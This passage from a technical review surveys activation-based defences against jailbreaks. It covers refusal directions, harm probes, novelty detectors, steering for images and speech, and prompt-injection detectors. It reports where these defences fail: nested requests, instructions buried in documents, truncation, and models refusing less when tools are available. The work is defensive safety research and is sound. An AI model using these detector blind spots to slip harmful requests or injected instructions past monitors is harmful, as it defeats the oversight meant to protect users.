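Farzam and colleagues describe performance on new goals as strong. On average, the last-layer version scored 73% on known goals and 72% on new ones. The chosen-layer version fell from 81% to 74%, losing most of its advantage. It fell most in Qwen2.5, where it had done best on known goals. The layer that works best on known goals may therefore not work best on new ones.

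The test varied the goals but not the type of attack. All the harmful examples came from one collection of reworded requests or from GPT-4.1's variations on them. FrameShield's results therefore don't show how it would perform on encoded text or odd-looking suffixes.

JBShield's accuracy was 95% in its original evaluation but 59% to 75% on GoalFrameBench. It scored 77% to 91% on the collection that supplied GoalFrameBench's harmful examples. GoalFrameBench includes harmless goals in elaborate framings, which may account for part of the decline.

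### Recognising that an attack is new

If detectors transfer poorly to new attack methods, it would help to know when a new method appears. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, test whether a stream of attack prompts matches any known method. For each prompt $x$ and known method $k$, they compute a p-value $p_k(x)$, roughly the share of calibration prompts from that method that are at least as far from its average activation as $x$ is. They then average the evidence over the last ten prompts and take the smallest result across the known methods:

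$$C_t = \min_k \frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=t-9}^{t} -\log p_k(x_r)$$

If the prompts come from a known method, the average for that method should be about 1. If every p-value for every known method is 0.05, $C_t$ is about 3. The detector raises an alarm when $C_t$ reaches a threshold three times in a row, so one unusual prompt is not enough to trigger it.

Qian and colleagues used eleven attack methods and four models, and treated each method in turn as unknown. In streams of 1,000 prompts that switched to the unknown method halfway through, the detector flagged 46% of the switches, and a version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream flagged 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in any of 1,835 streams from a single known method.

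The detectors tended to miss new methods whose activations resembled those of a known method. Across the eleven methods, the correlation between the detection rate and the distance to the nearest known method was 0.98. Qian and colleagues calculated this distance from the same p-values that trigger the alarm, so the strong correlation is unsurprising. The result still shows that "new" is a matter of degree. A probe trained on one method may also detect a similar one, but this experiment did not test that.

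Qian and colleagues also added the detectors to two existing jailbreak filters and sent every prompt after an alarm for stricter review. In a replay of recorded attacks on Llama 2, this raised the share of successful attacks intercepted from 40% to 47–50% for one filter and from 30% to 37–40% for the other. It also sent another 8% to 16% of the prompts for review. The streams contained only attack prompts, with one method at a time. On a real service, ordinary requests would also match no known attack method, so another filter would have to remove them first.

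### Reading position or training data

To separate the two causes, an experiment has to change one and hold the other constant. Alotaibi and Ahmed's comparison of layers comes close. The early-layer probe was much worse than the middle-layer probe at detecting plain harmful requests, so its failure comes largely from the layer it reads.

Probes transfer poorly between attack methods mainly because of what they have learned. Kirch and colleagues' probes used the same token throughout, but their accuracy still dropped on attack methods left out of the training data. This also happened with a non-linear probe.

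The misses in Doda's tests probably come from both the reading position and the training data. The classifier that used the whole prompt caught most of them after training on the same prompts, which suggests that the reading position matters, although it was also a different kind of classifier. But JBShield detected many known disguises from the final token alone once it had examples of them, so that token must contain some information that separates these prompts from ordinary ones, even if part of it concerns the disguise. Retraining Doda's final-token probes on wrapped requests, both harmful and harmless, would show how many of the misses come from the training data.

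A third possible reason is that, with some disguises, the model does not represent the request as harmful by the end of the prompt. The coding disguises in Chua and colleagues' experiments suppressed both the harmfulness and the refusal signals in the prompt. If the model does not represent the harm by then, changing the token position or improving the training data will not let a probe detect it before the model starts to answer.

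## Does a direction found in text work for images, video and speech?

Refusal directions computed from written prompts can make several models refuse harmful images and videos. They often make the same models refuse harmless images too, because images add an offset to every activation. Subtracting an estimate of that offset removes most of these false refusals. There is less evidence for speech, and steering vectors computed from recordings have failed.

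### How an image reaches the language model

In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns the image into a set of vectors, a projector converts them to the format of the language model's token vectors, and the language model processes these image tokens together with the text. Audio models have the same design, but with an audio encoder. Image tokens share the residual stream with text tokens, so researchers can apply a direction found in text without changing the model.

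Safety training on text may not work on images. Each text token has a fixed starting vector, but the projector that converts images into input for the language model can produce vectors unlike those of any token. Developers also do most safety training on text because harmful images are harder to collect.

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, measured how much refusal depends on the written part of a request. They used HADES, a collection of harmful images paired with harmful instructions. Five models refused 77% to 97% of these pairs. When the same images came with a neutral request to explain the activity shown, three of the models refused only 17% or 18% of the time, and two Qwen models refused 62% and 65%. When the models answered, they either failed to recognise the harm in the images or recognised it and answered anyway.

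### Text directions on images

If the models recognise the harm, strengthening the refusal signal should make them refuse harmful images and leave harmless ones alone. D'Incà and colleagues computed a difference in means at the final prompt token from 100 harmful prompts in MaliciousInstruct and 100 harmless ones in Alpaca. They kept only harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. Their first steering rule was

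$$\bar h = h + \alpha\,(\hat d^\top h)\,\hat d$$

where $\hat d$ is the text direction and $\alpha$ the strength. The rule amplifies whatever projection an activation already has. It works as intended only if harmful inputs have positive projections and harmless inputs negative ones.

Three models were asked to caption safe and unsafe images from the ViSU dataset. At most layers, steering made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the text direction transferred to images. But at layer 10 of Gemma 3 4B, steering made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe images. A larger $\alpha$ generally increased refusals for both safe and unsafe images.

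The activations showed why. Safe and unsafe images both projected strongly onto the refusal direction. D'Incà and colleagues measured the difference between them with a separation score:

$$\text{Sep} = \frac{1}{|H_{\text{unsafe}}|}\sum_{h \in H_{\text{unsafe}}} \cos(h, \hat d) \;-\; \frac{1}{|H_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{h \in H_{\text{safe}}} \cos(h, \hat d)$$

The score was close to zero in Gemma 3 and only slightly higher in Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5.

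### Subtracting the average image

To estimate what all images have in common, D'Incà and colleagues ran each model on randomly coloured images with no content. They averaged the activations at each layer and subtracted this average, $\mu_{\text{neu}}$, from the activations of real images:

$$h_c = h - \mu_{\text{neu}}$$

In Gemma 3, unsafe images then moved towards the refused text prompts, and safe images moved towards the answered prompts. The separation score rose in all three models.

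Subtracting the same vector from every activation leaves the differences between projections unchanged, so the higher score doesn't mean that the direction ranks images better. Suppose that safe images project 9 units onto the direction and unsafe images 11, and that all the activations have a length of about 20. The cosines are 0.45 and 0.55, so the score is 0.1. If subtracting the average lowers every projection by 10 and leaves activations of length 2, the cosines become −0.5 and 0.5 and the score rises to 1, although the projections still differ by 2 units. The text direction could already separate the two groups, but its zero point was in the wrong place, as expected from a baseline shift.

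The full method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), steers only when the corrected projection is positive:

$$s = \max(0,\ \hat d^\top h_c)\,\hat d, \qquad \bar h = h + \frac{r}{\lVert s \rVert + \epsilon}\,s$$

Here $r$ is the distance from $h_c$ to the nearer of two averages, one for refused and one for answered text prompts, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The length of $s$ equals the projection, so the projection's size almost cancels out. The method pushes an image with a positive projection towards refusal by about $r$, whatever the projection's size, and doesn't push an image with a negative projection. Zero therefore acts as a detection threshold, and if an offset raises the projections of safe images above zero, the method steers all of those images towards refusal.

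MARS intervenes at one layer, chosen mainly by how well the text direction separates a second set of text prompts. The table shows the percentage of ViSU images that each model refused to caption.

| Model | No steering, safe | No steering, unsafe | Without centring, safe | Without centring, unsafe | MARS, safe | MARS, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 | 18.2 | 4.0 | 26.4 | 1.3 | 43.3 |
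| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 7.3 | 68.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5 | 11.2 | 63.9 | 72.8 | 10.3 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 97.9 | 2.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 | 22.9 | 5.3 | 66.4 | 0.6 | 51.1 |

Molmo2 gives the clearest evidence of a baseline shift. Without centring, the method made the model refuse nearly everything. Subtracting one constant vector restored the distinction between harmful and harmless images, so the text direction must carry some information about harm in images. Eight coloured images gave nearly the same results as 128, so the offset is easy to estimate.

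Centring helped the two Qwen models less. The gap in refusal rates between unsafe and safe inputs was 83 points without centring and 76 with it in Qwen3-VL, and 61 and 51 in Qwen3.5. Centring worked like a higher threshold, as it reduced both false and correct refusals.

### What over-refusal remains, and what happens with video

MARS still made InternVL 3.5 refuse 10.3% of safe images and Molmo2 7.3%, compared with at most 0.5% before steering. Qwen3.5 had a larger problem that captioning did not reveal. It refused only 0.6% of safe images, but its accuracy fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on MMMU, a test of multimodal reasoning in many academic subjects, and from 35.6% to 24.5% on a harder version. The model lost about a quarter of its correct answers on the easier test and almost a third on the harder one, although D'Incà and colleagues call this modest over-refusal. The other four models kept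 their accuracy. A zero point that suits captioning may not suit other image tasks.

Video-SafetyBench pairs unsafe videos with requests that sound harmless. On this benchmark, MARS raised the refusal rate from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL, from 26.2% to 78.2% in Qwen3.5, and from 28.8% to 69.2% in Molmo2, but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL 3.5. The test contained no harmless videos, so it could not measure over-refusal.

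InternVL's result may be due to the model encoding harm in videos differently from harm in text. SASA, a classifier trained on the activations of harmful and harmless multimodal inputs, brought the model's refusals on the same videos to 76.9%. With SASA, the model refused only 4.9% of safe images, so it probably wasn't refusing everything. The activations seem to contain a signal of harm in videos that the text direction mostly misses.

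### A blank image changes refusal

The coloured images show that an image without content moves activations. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, tested whether such an image also changes behaviour. They attached a plain white image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky, none of which mentioned an image. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, making 22 settings.

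If $H$ is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, $F$ the share of harmless ones, and $z$ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, signal detection theory defines

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac12\,\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr)$$

The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well refusals distinguish harmful from harmless requests. The criterion $c$ measures how reluctant the model is to refuse. A pure baseline shift would change only $c$. In Qwen3-VL 2B, the blank image raised refusals of harmless requests from 40.0% to 74.1% and of harmful ones from 90.1% to 96.8%. This lowered $c$ by 0.73 and $d'$ by 0.34, so the model refused more and distinguished the two kinds of request somewhat less well.

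The image clearly changed the criterion in 17 of the 22 settings, making models refuse more in ten and less in seven. Whenever refusals of harmful and harmless requests both clearly changed, they rose or fell together. Sensitivity did not clearly change in 11 settings, fell in eight and rose in three.

The content of the image hardly mattered. Across the settings, the effect of one everyday photograph correlated at 0.97 with that of the blank image. Neutral text with as many tokens as the image did not reproduce the effect in 11 of the 15 settings that allowed a comparison, so added length doesn't explain most of the effect.

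### Where the blank image acts

In 19 settings, the image came after the request. A language model processes tokens from left to right, so the image could not affect the request's activations. Refusal still changed clearly in 14 of these settings. With this layout, a harm probe at the last instruction token gives the same score with or without the image, so it avoids the offset but can't detect a harmful picture that follows the text.

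Zhang and colleagues then prevented every position after the image from attending to the image tokens. They tested five models, including two versions of LLaVA 1.5 7B that other researchers had released with VLGuard, a safety dataset. They also used Zhao and colleagues' method to compute a refusal signal at the final prompt token. They worked out how this signal relates to refusal on text prompts, then used that relation to predict the image's effect. The table shows results for harmless requests. The first three columns give the percentage refused in a sample of 659 requests (100 for Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL), and the last two give the change in percentage points over all 1,319 requests.

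| Model | Text only | Blank image | Blank image, attention blocked | Actual change | Change predicted from the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 46 | 82 | 55 | +27.6 | +15.4 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, Clean | 20.0 | 4.6 | 9.1 | −16.6 | −13.3 |
| MiMo-VL 7B | 42.6 | 19.9 | 52.7 | −23.7 | −50.8 |
| Kimi-VL | 10 | 26 | 17 | +19.0 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, Mixed | 54.3 | 67.8 | 62.5 | +15.2 | −0.2 |

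Blocking attention clearly moved refusal back towards or past its text-only level in four of the models, but the result for Kimi-VL was uncertain. In the two LLaVA versions, the image came before the request, so blocking may also have changed how the model processed the request.

The refusal signal moved with behaviour in only three of the five models. In Kimi-VL, it distinguished refused from answered text requests with an AUROC of 0.94, but it barely moved when the image raised refusals by 19 points. A monitor that used this signal would have missed the change. The image must affect refusal in Kimi-VL and the Mixed version of LLaVA along another direction, or after the final prompt token.

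In Qwen3-VL 8B, Zhang and colleagues also added the image's average effect on the final prompt token to requests without an image, which raised refusals from 44 to 65 out of 100 harmless requests. Subtracting it from requests with the image lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Random directions of the same length had no clear effect. About half of the image's influence on refusals therefore passes through one constant vector at one position.

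### Do images push towards refusal or away from it?

The studies agree that images shift the baseline but disagree about which way. D'Incà and colleagues found that images project towards refusal. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, found that images suppress refusal, and that removing the images' average effect restores some of it.

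Yin and colleagues found that harmless and jailbreak images moved the activations in similar directions in five models, each tested at three layers. The cosines between the average shifts ranged from 0.75 to 0.99. In LLaVA 1.5 7B, subtracting the average shift of harmless images at layer 16 raised the refusal rate on jailbreak prompts with images from 16% to 62%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length had no effect.

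Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of prompts. Yin and colleagues used only requests that the models refused as plain text, so adding an image could lower the refusal rate but not raise it. The results also depend on how they measured refusal. The average gain across the models and layers was 41 points when they matched stock phrases, but only 8 points when Llama 3.1 8B judged the answers. The judge had already counted 81% to 95% of the answers to prompts with images as refusals before the intervention, and many of these were polite deflections without a stock phrase.

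Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that training also affects whether a blank image makes a model refuse more or less. The blank image made the Clean version of LLaVA refuse less and the Mixed version refuse more, although both have the same architecture. It also made the standard version of Qwen3-VL 8B refuse more and the reasoning-trained version refuse less.

How strongly an input projects onto the refusal direction poorly predicts whether the model will refuse it. In Gemma 3, safe images projected strongly onto this direction, but the unsteered model refused only 0.1% of them. The strong projection caused refusals only when a steering rule amplified it. Each model therefore needs separate baseline measurements for activations and behaviour.

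### Harmful words, harmful pictures and pictures of words

An offset common to all images does not show whether a model handles harmful pictures the way it handles harmful text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, built a test called VISAFE-EVAL to compare the two. It presents each of 472 harmful requests in 24 ways, combining eight image conditions with three kinds of written question. The images include harmful scenes and pictures of the request as written text. One of the questions is neutral and asks the model to list the steps of the activity in the image.

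The table gives the percentage refused for five of the ten models.

| Model | Harmful text, no image | Neutral question, harmful picture | Neutral question, picture of the harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.7 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 97.0 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning | 98.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 92.3 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B, reasoning | 79.2 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

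All ten models refused pictures of text more often than pictures of harmful scenes. Li and colleagues conclude that a model reads the words in the picture and then uses the safety mechanism it learned from text. But text also states a request more explicitly than a scene does, which may explain part of the gap.

Li and colleagues then searched each language model for safety neurons, single numbers within a layer that causally affect refusal. A probe picked out candidates whose values differed between refused harmful inputs and answered harmless ones. They replaced each candidate's value with its average on safe inputs and checked whether the model became less likely to start with a refusal. They repeated the search twice with the confirmed neurons held at those averages, because other neurons can take over when the main ones are disabled.

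Searching with text prompts turned up 48 to 130 safety neurons per model, on average less than 0.01% of all neurons. Searching with harmful pictures and a neutral question turned up zero to nine. Disabling the neurons found with text reduced refusals of openly harmful requests by 43 points on average, and refusals of harmful pictures with a neutral question by 20 points. Disabling the neurons found with pictures had no consistent effect. So refusals of harmful pictures depend partly on the same components as refusals of harmful text, which helps explain why text directions transfer.

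The evidence for Qwen2.5-VL only weakly supports Li and colleagues' further claim that visual safety is spread over at least 50 directions and text safety over about five. Removing one visual direction lowered refusals by 30 points and removing 50 lowered them by 53, but removing the same numbers of random directions lowered them by 5 and 25. Subtracting the random effect leaves 25 points for one direction and 28 for all 50, so almost all the specific effect comes from the first. Removing five text directions lowered refusals by only 5 points, which is far less than Arditi and colleagues achieved by removing one direction at every layer, and too little to show how many directions text refusal needs.

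Li and colleagues also concluded that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image", which Zhang and colleagues call incorrect. The two studies' measurements agree closely, however. The text largely decides clear cases, but adding an image can change whether a model refuses a borderline request. In Qwen3-VL 8B, both studies found that a blank image raised refusals of harmful requests from 97% to 98.5%. Zhang and colleagues saw a much larger rise, from 50.3% to 77.6%, for harmless requests that sound risky. Li and colleagues used ordinary harmless questions, for which refusals rose only from 2.0% to 5.3%. They also kept only harmful requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as text, and they limited their conclusion to such requests.

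### Speech

In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied spoken requests to two audio models, Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio. They used a speech synthesiser to read harmful requests aloud, and paired each with a similarly worded harmless request, such as how to obtain an official bank statement instead of how to fake one. They also gave the model a written instruction to provide detailed steps.

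They first tried two vectors computed from the recordings. One was the average activation for harmless speech minus the average for harmful speech. The other was the average for harmful recordings that a model refused minus the average for those it answered. Adding either vector made the models answer harmful requests more often.

The first vector's failure is weak evidence against steering with speech, because the vector points from harmful to harmless. This is the reverse of the usual refusal direction, so adding it should reduce refusals if the direction works normally. The second vector points towards refusal, so its failure is stronger evidence against the method. However, that vector may have captured some other difference in the refused recordings, such as their topics.

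Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to how the activations are arranged. In two-dimensional plots, harmful and harmless text overlapped in the early layers and separated in the middle ones, while harmful and harmless speech were separate at every layer. They infer that speech has no shared region through which steering could move an activation. But a difference in means exists however far apart two groups are, and two-dimensional plots can't show which directions later layers use.

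Their solution was to get the refusal signal from written text. For each harmful recording, they computed the activation twice, once with the normal instruction and once with "I cannot assist with that." added to it. The average difference is the steering vector:

$$v = \mu_{\text{harmful speech + refusal text}} - \mu_{\text{harmful speech}}$$

Both averages use the same recordings, so any constant offset from speech cancels. A defence that puts safety instructions in the prompt had raised Qwen2-Audio's refusal rate on harmless requests from 22% to 64%. To avoid such over-refusal, Lin and colleagues removed from $v$ the ten directions along which harmless speech varied most. They then added a tenth of the remaining vector to the activations while the model answered.

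The table shows the percentage of harmful requests answered and the balanced refusal rate, which is the average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing has a balanced refusal rate of 50%.

| Steering vector | Qwen2-Audio, harmful answered | Qwen2-Audio, balanced rate | Kimi-Audio, harmful answered | Kimi-Audio, balanced rate |
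|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 51.6 | 70.2 | 15.6 | 61.4 |
| harmful to harmless speech | 84.0 | 60.8 | 72.4 | 68.8 |
| answered to refused speech | 90.8 | 54.2 | 30.7 | 79.7 |
| SARSteer | 10.8 | 80.0 | 10.0 | 88.8 |

SARSteer reduced harmful answers in both models and improved the balance. On another set of spoken requests, made from AdvBench, Qwen2-Audio's balanced rate stayed at about 85%.

The vector would be a poor detector of harmful speech. Lin and colleagues report that the average projections of harmful and harmless speech differed by 0.47 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63 if the scores are normally distributed with equal variance. Their main comparison also leaves out the most direct test of transfer, computing an ordinary refusal direction from harmful and harmless text and applying it to speech. Two models are a small sample, given how much the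 effect of ablation varied between audio models in Foo and Lee's study.

### Detectors that read both text and images

A detector can avoid the transfer problem if its training data includes images. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) does this to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in an input to override the application's own). *HiddenDetect* (Jiang et al., 2025) also monitors hidden states for multimodal jailbreaks.

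SALLIE doesn't use a direction. It stores the final token's activations for about 65,000 training examples, both text and images, of which about 20,000 are malicious. For a new input, it finds the $k$ most similar stored activations at each layer and calculates what share of them are malicious. It averages these shares over a range of layers $\mathcal L$:

$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal L|}\sum_{l \in \mathcal L} \frac{\text{malicious examples among the } k \text{ nearest at layer } l}{k}$$

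Azov and colleagues set SALLIE's thresholds to flag at most 0.1% of harmless validation inputs, then tested it on jailbreak images and visual prompt injections from sources absent from the training data. With Phi-3.5 Vision as the host model, SALLIE flagged no harmless images. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.99, so it missed about 2% of the malicious images. RCS-KCD, an earlier detector that also compares activations with stored examples, had an F1 score of 0.97 but flagged 9% of harmless images.

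Text was harder. When Azov and colleagues tuned every setting for Phi-3.5, SALLIE flagged 0.5% of harmless text, five times the limit used in validation, while RCS-KCD flagged 32%. On text and images combined, SALLIE's F1 score was 0.87.

Thresholds did not carry over between models. Azov and colleagues applied settings chosen on other models to Gemma 4 E2B, using stored activations from Gemma itself. The F1 score was 0.68 on images and 0.62 on text. Resetting only the threshold raised these to 0.98 and 0.79, so most of the loss on images came from a misplaced threshold, while text had another problem that a new threshold could not fix.

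The test images may also have made detection too easy. The jailbreak images show harmful requests as text, and Azov and colleagues also turned some of the prompt injections into pictures of text. The harmless images came from collections of questions about pictures. A detector could therefore score well by responding to large blocks of text in an image, without recognising an attack. Testing SALLIE on harmless pictures of text in the same style would show whether it does this.

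## Does it hold for structured data, tool outputs and long contexts?

Structured data, tool outputs and long documents reach a language model as text tokens, without the separate encoder that images and speech need. They can still differ greatly from the short requests in most datasets used to find refusal directions. Researchers have hardly tested refusal directions on structured data. When models have access to tools, they refuse fewer harmful requests and the refusal direction is usually less active, but restoring its activity prevents only some of the unsafe actions. In long contexts, a harmful passage can have almost no effect on a detector that averages over thousands of harmless tokens.

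### Code, answer formats and encoded text

Published tests of refusal directions on tables, source code or JSON (a text format that stores data in named fields) are hard to find. The closest are Chua and colleagues' experiments, in which coding disguises suppressed both the harm and refusal signals. Those disguises were meant to hide a harmful request, so a spreadsheet with an openly harmful instruction in one cell might give a different result.

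Older behavioural evidence suggests that models refuse less often when a harmful request includes code. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews 13 collections of malicious-code prompts, including RMCBench from 2024. The 11 models tested on RMCBench refused 40.4% of harmful requests that described the code in words, but only 11.5% of those that supplied code as input. These models are now out of date, and the rates don't show whether the models failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and complied anyway.

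*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that models refuse multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge less often when they have to reply with a single letter. The study computed a refusal direction in Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B from prompts the models had refused or answered. It then compared how closely the activations for multiple-choice and open-ended questions aligned with that direction near the end of the prompt. Low alignment there is ambiguous, because the model may have missed the harm, or it may have recognised the harm but be preparing to write "B" instead of a refusal. A harm probe at the last token of the question itself could help distinguish these cases.

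*Trojan-Speak* (Sel, He and colleagues, 2026) found that probes detected harmful content in encoded text well when the model understood the encoding. This fits the view that the signal is missing when a model can't decode the text.

### Requests nested in other structures

A harmful request can also be embedded in another task, such as completing a document. *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem et al., 2026) tested harm probes on such requests in diffusion language models. These models start with a row of masked answer positions and fill in many at once over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. They therefore have activations for the answer before they have written any of it.

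Hazimeh and colleagues trained two linear probes on 1,024 plain harmful requests and 1,024 harmless ones. The prompt probe used the average activation over the prompt, and the answer probe used the average over the masked answer positions. A third detector, ReFuse, took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. The table shows the percentage of attacks on LLaDA 8B that succeeded, meaning the detector passed the request and the model gave a harmful answer.

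| Type of request | No detector | Prompt probe | Answer probe | ReFuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (HarmBench) | 13.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Automatically reworded | 100.0 | 1.7 | 30.0 | 0.6 |
| Nested in another task | 100.0 | 23.3 | 39.4 | 14.4 |
| Text mixed with mask tokens | 97.1 | 63.4 | 6.3 | 8.6 |

The prompt probe worked well on new wording but much less well on new structure. The answer probe caught most of the attacks that the prompt probe missed when the prompt mixed text with mask tokens, but only some when the request was nested in another task. In another model, Dream 7B, the combined detector barely helped with nested requests, and 87% of these attacks still succeeded.

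The prompt probe averages its input, which may explain part of its weakness. Nesting surrounds the harmful words with harmless ones, reducing the harmful words' share of the average. The harmless test sets (science questions, mathematics problems, Python exercises and XSTest) don't show how often the probes would flag a harmless request with the same nested structure.

Ordinary language models have no masked answer positions, so this remedy doesn't apply to them directly. The closest equivalent is to monitor the model while it generates text. Chua and colleagues found that harm signals reappeared during generation for several kinds of jailbreak.

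### Instructions hidden in documents

Tool outputs such as emails and web pages can contain prompt injections. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested how three published injection detectors respond to structure and content. These detectors are text classifiers with no access to the main model's activations, so the results don't cover linear directions.

The experiment varied the type of instruction and whether it appeared alone or inside a document. The instructions were either openly harmful or worded harmlessly but meant to hijack the model's task, for example by making it reply in code. The table shows the average probability of an attack that each detector assigned.

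| Detector | Hijack, alone | Hijack, in a document | Harmful, alone | Harmful, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

The detectors' scores mostly fell when instructions were placed inside a document. A detector that recognised indirect injections should give higher scores there, because an instruction becomes an indirect injection only when it is inside a document. The larger Prompt Guard model responded mainly to harmful wording. ProtectAI responded to the hijacking instruction on its own, but much less when it was inside a document.

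Biswas then checked whether this drop came from length. ProtectAI's average score was 0.007 with 600 characters of a coherent document around the instruction, and 0.600 with the same amount of neutral padding. The drop therefore came from the type of surrounding text, not its length. A refusal direction could fail in the same way, but testing this would mean measuring activations for the same instruction with and without a document around it.

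In a larger test, the three detectors missed 69%, 69% and 97% of hijacking instructions in documents. Some of these misses may simply be due to truncation. Biswas placed each instruction at the end of its document and cut inputs to 512 tokens, so the detectors may never have received the instructions in longer documents.

A fourth detector, Qwen2.5 7B prompted to act as a judge, had an AUROC of 0.909 on the hijacking instructions but still missed 80.5% of them. Its threshold came from prompts without documents. The judge ranked most attacks above harmless documents, so much of its failure came from a shift in its baseline scores when documents were present.

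### Models refuse less when they have tools

To use tools, a model receives a written description of each function it can call, including the data each call requires. It can then reply with a structured call instead of prose. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of these changes on eight open models. They used harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for AI agents. The table shows the percentage of tasks that five of the models refused.

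| Model | Ordinary chat | Told to act as an agent, no tools | Tools visible, told to reply in words | Told to call a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 79.4 |

Telling a model to act as an agent usually made little difference to how often it refused. Refusals fell once the tools were visible, even when the instructions asked for a text reply, and fell further when the model had to call one. Differences in scoring could explain part of the drop, because Rodríguez and colleagues used a judge model for the first two conditions but checked for calls to the relevant functions in the others.

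Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found a similar gap in five models, including Llama 3.1 70B, which was also in the AgentHarm tests. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and two tool versions. They used fixed rules to identify unsafe calls, such as requests for protected patient data. Between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3 14B) of the requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe call in the ordinary tool version. Safety reminders in the system prompt reduced the figure to 39% in Qwen3 and 3% in Gemma 3 27B. The tool versions also named specific tools, so their wording differed from that of the chat versions.

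Tools have a smaller effect on refusal in models that work with images. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on harmful requests about images. When the models could zoom, tag objects, read text or run code, the share of harmful requests they failed to refuse rose from 32.3% to 38.0% on average across three benchmarks, and it rose in every model.

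Takehi and colleagues suggest that the request becomes less prominent as tool outputs accumulate. Failures were more common after more tool calls, but this is weak evidence, because a model that recognises the harm immediately may refuse without calling a tool. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer is a better test, and it reduced failures by 7.6% on average. That would be about 3 percentage points, or half the increase caused by tools, if the figure is a relative reduction, but more than the whole increase if it is in percentage points.

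The content of the tool outputs seems to matter little. When Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with one that returned the original image unchanged, the failure rate stayed at about 34%. The fake tool showed the model the image again on every call, which suggests that the benefit of repetition comes mostly from the repeated text. Takehi and colleagues measured only the models' answers, so none of these results shows what happens inside the models.

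### The refusal direction when tools are available

Gupta and colleagues also computed a direction in each model as the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless chat prompts at the final prompt token, then projected the tool prompts onto it. In four of the five models, the projections were lower when tools were available. Within the tool prompts, a lower projection predicted an unsafe call in all five models, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.86. If the scores for prompts with and without unsafe calls followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with these AUROCs would catch only about 9% to 21% of unsafe calls at a 1% false positive rate.

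Gupta and colleagues tested whether the lower projection caused the unsafe calls by resetting it to its value for the matching chat prompt. This prevented 13% to 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, and less than half in most models. When the reset prevented an unsafe call, the model usually made no call rather than a safer one. Steering more strongly towards refusal nearly eliminated unsafe calls, but only at strengths that also suppressed harmless tool use or degraded the output.

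These experiments may understate what a well-chosen direction could do. Gupta and colleagues selected the layer where the difference in means was largest, not where ablation had the greatest effect on refusal. Ablating the chosen direction made Qwen3 and Gemma 3 refuse more. Adding Gemma 3's direction to harmless prompts had no effect, so it failed both usual tests for a refusal direction. It could still help predict unsafe calls, since detecting and steering can require different directions.

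Rodríguez and colleagues found that the models' activations still distinguished harmful from harmless requests when tools were available, and that this harm signal transferred between chat and tool prompts. At the same level of the signal, however, the models were much less likely to refuse when they had tools.

This is compatible with the lower projections that Gupta and colleagues found, since the tool descriptions could have lowered them by shifting the baseline. In that case, a harm probe could still be useful when the model fails to refuse, if the probe's threshold is suited to tool prompts.

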